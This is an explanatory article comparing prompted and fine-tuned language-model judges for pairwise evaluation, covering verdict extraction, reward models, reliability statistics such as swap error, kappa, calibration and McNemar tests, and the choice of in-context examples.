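# Fine-tuned and prompted AI judges for pairwise comparison: reliability, interpretability and cost

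## What the two kinds of judge are

Developers who compare chatbots or rank search results now often show a language model two candidate texts and ask which is better, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A model in this role is a *judge*, and choosing the better of two responses to the same request is a *pairwise comparison*.

A developer can prepare a judge in two main ways. One is to steer the model only through the text of its prompt, which gives a *prompted judge*. The other is to train the model further on comparisons that people have already decided, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This training is called *fine-tuning*, and it produces a *fine-tuned judge*.

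### One comparison, two judges

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, assembled 419 comparisons in which one answer is objectively better. One request reads "What happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia?" The first answer reports an independence referendum in one sentence. The second is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum. The researchers marked the first answer as better, and that recorded choice is the *label*. They designed the pair to mislead judges, since the longer answer looks more informative. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of the cases, which makes the labels unusually reliable.

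The basic prompt in Zeng and colleagues' experiments contains instructions to select the better output for the given instruction, with no explanation and no ties, followed by the request and the two answers, marked (a) and (b). A judge that gets instructions but no labelled examples is *zero-shot*. Zeng and colleagues also tried putting solved cases before the real one. In one, the request is to describe an ophthalmologist's job briefly. One answer is accurate, the other describes a doctor who "pokes and prods at your eyes", and the label favours the accurate one. The Catalonia question follows this solved case in the prompt. Adapting a model by putting labelled examples in its prompt is called *in-context learning*. A judge is *few-shot* if it gets a handful of examples and *many-shot* if it gets dozens or more.

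For a fine-tuned judge, the ophthalmologist case would be one of thousands of training examples. The training software gives the model each request with its two answers, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights to make the labelled verdict more probable. After training, the model is given the Catalonia question with no examples in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fine-tuned judge built from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters. The training labels were 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

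Fine-tuned and prompted judges formally do the same job. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mapping a question and two responses to a verdict, with an optional written explanation. The two kinds of judge differ in where the information from the labels is stored, which has practical consequences.

An example in a prompt affects only the call that contains it and leaves the model itself unchanged. A developer can therefore change the judge's criterion quickly by editing the prompt, but every call has to include the examples, which adds to its cost. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked judgments to their GPT-4 prompt, each call became four times as expensive. Fine-tuning has upfront costs for collecting labels and training the model, but its effect then persists without any examples in the prompt. Changing the criterion may take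 new labels and another training run, and someone has to store and host the altered weights.

### Reading off the verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to have it write one. Zheng and colleagues asked for a short comparison followed by a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A program then searched the text for the letter. This works only if the model follows the format. Before it was fine-tuned as a judge, Vicuna-13B produced unusable output in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. Often it named the better answer in an ordinary sentence, which the program could not parse. The fine-tuned version had no such failures because they had replaced free text with a choice among three classes, A, B and tie.

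The other way is to look at the probabilities the model gives each possible letter. Before a language model outputs a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran every pair twice with the answers in opposite orders, recorded the logits for "A", "B" and "C", and combined the two runs.

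A judge might, for example, give the referendum answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. If the judge only wrote a letter, its verdict would be the same both times. The probabilities average to 0.75, and the difference between them shows that the order had some influence. If the second probability had been 0.4, the judge's choice would have changed, and the pair would have counted towards its *swap error*, the share of comparisons on which the choice changes when the responses trade places. This method requires access to the model's logits, which not every commercial model exposes, so Tripathi and colleagues ran their evaluations on open models.

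### Generative judges and scalar reward models

A judge that writes its verdict as text is a *generative judge*. The related scalar reward model is also trained on pairwise labels and is easy to confuse with a fine-tuned judge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer converts a language model's internal representation of the last token into one number. The reward model scores the referendum answer together with its request, and scores the paragraph about Catalonia separately. The response with the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, applies this rule when it tests reward models alongside generative judges.

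Training such a model on comparisons requires a rule that connects two separate scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so one writes p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

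P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B).

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the referendum answer scores 2.0 and the other answer scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid converts this to a predicted chance of about 82% that a person prefers the referendum answer. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Training raises the predicted probability of the choice the person made.

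A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect the result. Because it gives each answer to a request a single score, it also cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Generative pairwise judges have neither guarantee, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes such cycles as a pervasive problem. However, a reward model does not provide a written explanation. Lambert also notes that generative judges tend to score lower than scalar reward models on benchmarks built for reward models, so a generative judge is not necessarily more accurate.

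The fine-tuned Vicuna falls between the two. It reads both answers together, as a generative judge does, but returns a class label instead of text.

### Why compare pairs at all

The alternative to a pairwise comparison is a *pointwise rating*, which scores one response on its own. Ratings need a shared scale, but raters differ in what they think a 6 out of 7 means. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment is based on the idea that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one.

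*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in law by comparing pairwise judgments with scoring against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, which here added and deducted points. It used 30 tasks modelled on the work of large law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or answering the arguments in a summary judgment brief. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for intermediate, good and excellent work on six dimensions, including precision and completeness, which gave the three responses an intended order that did not depend on either method of assessment. Fifty-one lawyers alternated between methods from task to task, scoring three responses against the rubric on one task and choosing the better response in each of three pairs on the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

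Comparisons recovered the intended order much better:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the higher-quality output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row looks much more dramatic than the second because of pooling. Many independent votes can produce a dependable ranking even if each is only modestly better than a coin flip. Pooling does not correct a rubric that measures the wrong things, because every lawyer who uses it makes the same error. Better rubrics might have closed some of the gap.

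Length is a more serious complication, because the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons in which a newly generated version of the weaker output was longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal work tends to be long, but the headline figures probably overstate how well comparisons reflect legal substance.

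Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight AI judges, and all eight did better with comparisons than with the rubric. GPT-5.4 favoured the higher-quality output in 59.9% of comparisons, against 42.7% under the rubric. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 89.0% and 46.5%. A rule that always picked the longer text would have scored about 99%, so the Opus result doesn't show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

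Other studies of AI judges also suggest that comparisons work better than single ratings. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated how hard test questions were. Its comparisons correlated with difficulty at .404 and its single ratings at .183. Part of the reason may be that single scores often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge giving single scores used only about 20 distinct values, so most pairs of answers to the same prompt tied and the choice between them was left to chance. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison almost always produced a winner and recovered information missing from the coarse scores.

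But pairwise judges usually pick a winner even when neither answer is better. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, and told the judge to consider nothing else. Single scores correctly tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie on 2% to 7%. The researchers also took pairs on which a judge had already stated a preference and rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts, against 9% of verdicts derived from single scores.

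These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the format may matter less for a stronger judge. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 85% of non-tied cases whether it compared answers or scored them one at a time. Overall, the evidence favours comparing answers when there is a real difference to detect, but style and length can decide close calls.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of texts. Judging every pair among n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten texts and 4,950 for a hundred. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training a chatbot against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training it against a pointwise one. One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to judge only a sample of the pairs and use a Bradley-Terry model to estimate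 each text's strength from the results.

### From prompted GPT-4 to trained judges

Interest in judges grew quickly in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human experts' labels on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties. This share is called *agreement*, and between the experts themselves it was 81%. Calls to GPT-4 were expensive, so researchers soon trained smaller models as judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, all from 2023, among the early ones. Many of these judges learned by imitating a larger teacher model's verdicts and explanations. Later work added training on contrasts between good and bad judgments, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the correct verdict and doesn't need a teacher's explanations. By 2026 researchers were training both pairwise and pointwise judges to reason at length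 before deciding.

Singh and colleagues summarise the case for training as many practitioners see it: fine-tuned judges are smaller than prompted frontier models, perform better, and are less affected by common biases. A broader version is that trained judges are more reliable and easier to interpret but cost more to set up. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

Reliability covers both agreement with labels and whether verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers. In the Vicuna experiment, training raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 16.2% at best to 65.0%, equal to zero-shot GPT-4. Agreement with people reached 85.5% without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%, but with ties included it was 56.8% against GPT-4's 66%. The experiment also changed the output format, so training alone may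 not explain the gain. Adding three examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency to 77.5% without any training, though its agreement with people stayed about the same.

It is less clear which kind of judge is more interpretable. Zheng and colleagues called judges interpretable because they write explanations, which favours prompted judges and fine-tuned ones that still produce text, but the fine-tuned Vicuna returned only a class. A fluent explanation also does not establish what produced the verdict. Anyone with the weights can inspect a model's internal activations, for instance by training a small classifier on them, called a *probe*. This works on an open model that nobody has fine-tuned too, so whether fine-tuning makes a model easier to understand is a separate question.

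A fine-tuned judge needs labels and computing time before its first comparison, while a prompted judge with many examples costs more per comparison. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how many comparisons the judge will make before the task changes.

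## How to test whether a judge is reliable

Prompted and fine-tuned judges can take the same reliability test, and the first step is to assemble labelled pairs.

### Building the test set

The test pairs should come from the task the judge will do, because good results on one set of comparisons often don't carry over to another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. The judges' MT-Bench scores are close together, so a small difference in score can move a judge many places. But Llama 3.3's JudgeBench score was also low, matching 66% of the labels when the best judge matched 96%. The pairs should also include answers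 from current models, since a judge may do worse on these than on older ones.

The developer then sets some labelled pairs aside and keeps them out of training and prompts. All pairs from the same source item, usually a request, should stay on the same side of this split. Six answers to one request, for example, make 15 pairs. If ten of those go into training and five into the test, a fine-tuned judge can learn which answers tend to win and score well without having learned the criterion. A prompted judge has the same unfair advantage if the examples in its prompt share a request with the test pairs.

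Related pairs also make a test less precise than its size suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results within a group move together:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s is the score on one item (1 if right, 0 if wrong), s̄ is the average score, n is the number of items, and c indexes the groups. If results within groups are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

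The labels need checking too, so two or more people should label at least a sample of the pairs. How far people agree depends heavily on the task. Experts agreed on 94% of Zeng and colleagues' clear-cut cases. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 200 instructions by hand and found agreement of only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges scored 0.08 to 0.17 on the same scale when they compared strong, closely matched chatbots, but a low score on data like these is weak evidence that a judge is unreliable.

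A judge can, however, agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose two people each pick the better answer with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 81% agreement between Zheng and colleagues' experts then implies a q of about 0.89. A perfect judge would match one expert's labels about 89% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% is possible even though it exceeds 81%. A score of 97% on such labels would be suspicious and might point to a leak.

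### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is easy to understand but depends on how often a judge would match the labels by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement expected if the judge and the labeller chose independently but kept their overall shares of A, B and tie. If 90% of labels are A and 10% are B, and the judge answers in the same proportions, then p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero.

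In a pairwise test without ties, the developer can arrange the pairs so that half the labels are A and half are B. Chance agreement is then 0.5 however often the judge picks A, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Kappa therefore adds no information beyond the agreement rate, though it still helps when ties are allowed or the labels are unbalanced.

Norman and colleagues report agreement of about 85% on MT-Bench but a kappa near 0.48. Most of this gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, which explains only a small part of it. If chance agreement (p_e) is one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to matching only about 65% of all labels. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counted ties like any other label on 400 MT-Bench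 pairs, and its best setup reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. It is worth checking whether two published agreement figures both include ties before comparing them.

Neither measure shows whether a judge had a good reason for its choice. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations in which one contains a single planted flaw. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation and also named the flawed turn and the type of flaw, whereas a judge scored on agreement alone would also get credit for a lucky guess.

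### Running each pair in both orders

Each pair should go to the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders. Swap error, which measures how often the verdict changes with the order, averaged 31.4% for eight zero-shot judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026). It doesn't measure whether the verdicts match the labels, so it helps to report *consistent accuracy* as well. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of speech recordings, defines this as the share of all pairs on which the judge is correct in both orders.

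Suppose a judge never declares a tie, flips on 25% of pairs, and is right on 80% of the rest. Its consistent accuracy is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. On a pair where it flips, it must be right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs count as half right on average:

order-averaged accuracy = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 72.5%

Another judge might flip on only 5% of pairs and be right on about 74% of the rest. Its order-averaged accuracy would also be 72.5%, but its consistent accuracy would be 70%.

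Testing a judge in only one order can be badly misleading. If the better response always comes first, the first judge will score 85% if all its flips favour the first position and 60% if they all favour the second. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, always showed the better response first, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) shuffled the order before using the data in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

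A judge may change its verdict even when it gets the identical prompt again, so not every flip after a swap is due to order. Lukassen and colleagues sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the order was swapped. They call the difference the *excess*. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and are mostly language models fine-tuned for this purpose. One of them, Solar Decide, changed about a tenth of its verdicts on repetition. All eight showed position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, compared with at most 6 for five prompted models from 2026. Averaging a decision model's probabilities over both orders necessarily removes this bias. It doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

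A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts in Norman and colleagues' study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But it also had the strongest position bias, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Swapping the order of the responses exposes position bias but misses other failures. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response or always declares a tie has a swap error of zero.

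### Close pairs and transitivity

A flip matters less when the two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52.5% of the time, so the two verdicts are almost equally likely. With a difference of 3, it wins 95% of the time, so a flip is strong evidence of an error. To test how this affects rankings, Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and checked the resulting rankings against human ones.

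Consistency over all pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.559, which was not statistically significant with only 12 combinations of judge and text collection. Consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.897. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs after their order was swapped, but its ranking still correlated with the teachers' at 0.676. GPT-5.4-nano gave the same verdict on 78%, and its ranking's correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.691.

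A developer who ranks many texts and runs the judge on each pair in both orders can tolerate many changed verdicts on close pairs. Someone who uses a judge to pick the best of several similar answers can tolerate far fewer, because most of the pairs are close.

A *transitivity* check compares verdicts across three or more texts. If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Brocai and Becker found no true cycles once they combined the verdicts from the two presentation orders. Most violations involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C, which can be reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. The violation rate also tracked swap inconsistency closely (r = 0.928), so the check added little new information. *Who can we trust?* found pervasive cycles, and the results may differ partly because combining orders turns flips into ties. Like swap error, transitivity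 doesn't measure correctness, since a judge that ranked texts by length would be perfectly transitive.

### Calibration

If a judge gives probabilities, a developer can also test its *calibration*, meaning whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The *expected calibration error* sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

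ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

The *Brier score* is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the judge gave to the response labelled as better. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error. On CALM's set of general user questions, Solar Decide's average confidence was 90%, but it was right in only 67% of cases, and its calibration error was 0.25. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

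A judge can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. For example, a judge that is 70% confident about every pair and right on 70% of them has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check. Better calibration also didn't go with less bias in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

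Confidence was still useful for finding fragile verdicts. In most of the bias tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Norman and colleagues left out calibration because most providers in their study did not expose token probabilities.

### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Small differences between judges are often noise. If a judge is 70% accurate on 400 independent pairs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 70% plus or minus 4.5 points.

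If two judges see the same pairs, the developer can compare them using only the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong, called discordant pairs. Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, the first judge alone got 36 right and the second alone got 24 right. The first judge then scores 3 percentage points higher, and there are 60 discordant pairs. If the judges were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. The *McNemar test* calculates how often 60 tosses would split at least this unevenly. This would happen about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the test does not show a reliable difference. If the true rates were the same as in this sample, the developer would need roughly 1,300 pairs in total for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

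Whether a gain is statistically significant depends on the number of discordant pairs as well as the size of the gap. When Soumik combined verdicts from both orders for Llama 3.3 70B, agreement rose by the same 3 points on 400 pairs. Only 40 pairs were discordant, and they split 26 to 14, so the gain was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.082). Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from combining both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Its discordant pairs split 69 to 23, and the gain was clearly significant.

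The test assumes the pairs are independent. If many pairs share a request, counting the requests on which each judge does better is safer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports tests both on single pairs and on larger units. Trying many judges or prompts raises the chance that one looks better by luck, so the significance threshold should be stricter. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles this correction, clustered standard errors and the choice of sample size.

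### SAGE, a test without human labels

Measuring swap error and transitivity doesn't require labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both in a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so their quality is much closer. The judge compares all 15 pairs for each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 judgments and costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

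SAGE has two measures, and lower is better for both:

- *Intra-pair instability* (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the second verdict is not the reverse of the first. It is a swap error that also counts changes to or from a tie.
- *Weak total order violation* (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

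TOV adds less to IPI than it seems to. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. On the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Pro had an IPI of 0.250, which accounts for 3.75 of its TOV of 4.08.

Across 13 prompted models, SAGE's two measures correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two labelled benchmarks, so SAGE is a useful, cheap screen for ordinary models. But a judge that always declares a tie would get a perfect score, as would one that always picks the longer answer. Fine-tuning can teach a judge this kind of shortcut, making its verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

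Feng and colleagues compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they were trained from. The table gives IPI before and after fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.245 | 0.687 → 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.515 | 0.687 → 0.757 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.213 | 0.815 → 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.369 | 0.815 → 0.643 |
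| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 0.399 → 0.368 | 0.765 → 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 → 0.125 | 0.573 → 0.440 |

Five of the six improved on both the easy and hard versions. JudgeLRM-3B barely improved on the easy version and got worse on the hard one. Feng and colleagues suggest that its training data contained biases and that the smaller model was more prone to overfit to them, but they did not test this explanation directly.

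Fine-tuning usually made a given model more consistent, but choosing a newer model helped more. A judge that picked A or B by coin toss would have an IPI of 0.5, and all four base models did worse than that on the hard version. After fine-tuning, only M-Prometheus-3B and Skywork-Critic-8B scored below 0.5. Qwen3-4B, a newer model with no special training as a judge, scored 0.388 with a prompt alone, better than all six fine-tuned judges.

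People were not fully consistent either. Twenty graduate-level annotators had an IPI of 0.145 on a sample of the easy version and 0.332 on the hard one. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures combine order effects with ordinary disagreement between annotators. They therefore don't show that Gemini-2.5-Pro, at 0.250, is more consistent than an individual person.

Feng and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. In one experiment, the judge wrote a rubric for the question and then used it for every pair of answers, which lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Their explanation is that without a rubric, judges apply different criteria to different pairs. This can't fully explain the drop in IPI, which compares two verdicts on the same pair, but criteria may also shift from one call to the next.

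In the main experiment, the judges wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. Without the explanation, ten of the 13 models became less consistent on the easy version. On the hard version, seven got worse and six got better. Qwen3-30B's IPI rose from 0.413 to 0.649, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that weaker models need the explanation more, but GPT-4o-mini improved without it and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Whether an explanation helps on close pairs seems to depend on the model, so a developer would have to test the judge with and without one.

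## Choosing the examples that go in the prompt

Labelled pairs can be used as examples in a judge's prompt as well as test cases. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) lays out each example as the request, response A, response B and a line with the correct verdict. Its prompts ask a model to write judging programs, but the same layout suits an ordinary judge.

Before choosing any examples, a developer should divide the labelled pairs into a pool to draw examples from, a development set for comparing prompts, and a test set for the final check. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, split their data with a hash, a function that always turns the same text into the same number, so each pair stays in the same part even if someone later reorders or filters the data. They hashed the request together with both responses, but hashing the request alone would also put all pairs from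 the same request in the same part.

### How many examples to show

Each example makes the prompt longer. If a zero-shot judgment takes 1,000 tokens and each example adds 1,000, a judgment with 32 examples takes 33,000. Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders then takes 660 million tokens, compared with 20 million without examples. Caching can make the repeated part of the prompt cheaper if the examples stay the same.

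A few examples may capture most of the benefit. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, tried to predict how individual people would judge pairs of chatbot responses. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who chose A, B or neutral on 100 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. For each person and task, 40 judgments formed the pool of examples and the other 60 formed the test. This table gives the share of test judgments that the models predicted correctly, averaged over four models and, where there were examples, four kinds of example:

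| Examples from the same person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Including one example in the prompt worked slightly worse than including none, and going from four to eight barely helped. The gains were also modest. Always predicting a person's most frequent label did about as well as the models with examples, and the differences were not statistically significant on either task.

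The useful number of examples varies with the task. *RAGalyst* (2025), which tested judges of question-answering systems, got its best results with eight examples when the judge assessed whether an answer was correct, but examples did not help when it assessed whether a question was answerable. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), a model marked names of people, places and other entities in text to produce training data for a smaller model, and the gains continued up to about 75 to 100 human-labelled examples. The model had to learn many specific labelling conventions for that task, so the result is a poor guide to how many examples a pairwise judge needs.

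### The many-shot study of GPT-4o

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use far more examples. Llama 3 70B, an open model, answered 200 school maths problems, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers planned to use up to 128 examples but also reported results for 256 and 512.

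Song and colleagues compared two templates. In the first, every example had a question, an answer, a rating and a written reason. The second began with questions and answers that had no ratings or reasons, followed by four complete examples. They describe this as a comparison of examples with and without reasons, but the examples without reasons also lacked ratings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

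Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed from one run to another. Complete examples, with questions, answers and evaluations, made the ratings more consistent, and the effect grew as more were added. Examples without evaluations made almost no difference. At 256 and 512 examples, consistency stopped improving, but the measured quality of the evaluations kept rising. A prompt with 128 complete examples was about 70 times as long as a prompt with one.

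These results provide little evidence about whether many examples make a judge more accurate, because Song and colleagues used no human labels. GPT-4o had written the ratings and reasons in the examples earlier, when its own prompt contained none. To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4o compare its evaluations with and without examples and choose the better one. GPT-4o became more consistent when its prompt contained many of its own ratings, but it could have been consistently too generous.

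### Examples and agreement with people

A later study, *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), did measure agreement with people and found almost no benefit. It tested three models on 29 tasks, most of which involved rating a text on a scale. Each prompt included one example of each possible label, chosen from examples on which the human raters agreed. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 points for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 points for Llama 3 70B.

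The effect of the examples varied widely between tasks. When Claude rated the fluency of summaries, its agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, but its average change across the other 28 tasks was slightly negative. Only one of the 29 tasks was pairwise, and it used some of the comparisons that Zeng and colleagues assembled. On that task, two examples lowered Mixtral's agreement from 77.2% to 71.8% and Llama's from 86.5% to 81.1%, while Claude's stayed at about 85%.

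The two studies don't contradict each other. Song and colleagues measured whether one model repeated its own ratings with many examples in the prompt, whereas van den Burg and colleagues measured whether three models matched people with only a few. Examples can improve consistency without improving agreement with people. The number of examples and the choice of models may also explain part of the difference.

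Van den Burg and colleagues got much more from their labels by using them to correct the model's output. They used up to 100 labelled items per task to fit a mapping that, in effect, replaces each model label with the human label that most often went with it. In a medical task, the models often answered "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Correcting such mismatches raised Claude's agreement on that task from 5.6% to 79.9%.

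The headline average improvement of 142% is relative, and a few tasks that started near zero dominate it. In percentage points, Claude's average gain from the mapping was about 10, still far more than the 0.8 from examples. However, the mapping is of little use to a pairwise judge. Replacing every A with B helps only if the judge is usually wrong, and the mapping changed nothing on the pairwise task.

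These models are old, but newer ones don't reliably benefit from examples either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The test replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label. The model passes if disagreement among the three labels rises by no more than 10%.

Models passed in 37.3% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset without examples, and in 35.3% with a few examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with examples, up from 13, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell from seven of 17 to five. More examples helped on some datasets. The best overall method passed in 41.3% of cases by taking a majority vote over three prompts: one plain, one with examples and one with an instruction to reason first.

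### Which examples to show

The simplest option is to write one set of examples and use it for every comparison. Another is to draw a new random set from the pool each time. A third is to retrieve the examples most similar to the comparison being judged. Software does this by converting each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and picking the examples whose embeddings are nearest to that of the comparison.

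Es (2025) compared these options in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a post on the blog of Ragas, which makes evaluation software. Instead of comparing pairs, the judges gave a pass/fail verdict on whether an answer covered all the points in an expert's notes. The dataset had about 200 items. Scores are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. For the last column, a coding agent rewrote the prompt using labelled samples.

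| Model | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 93.6 |
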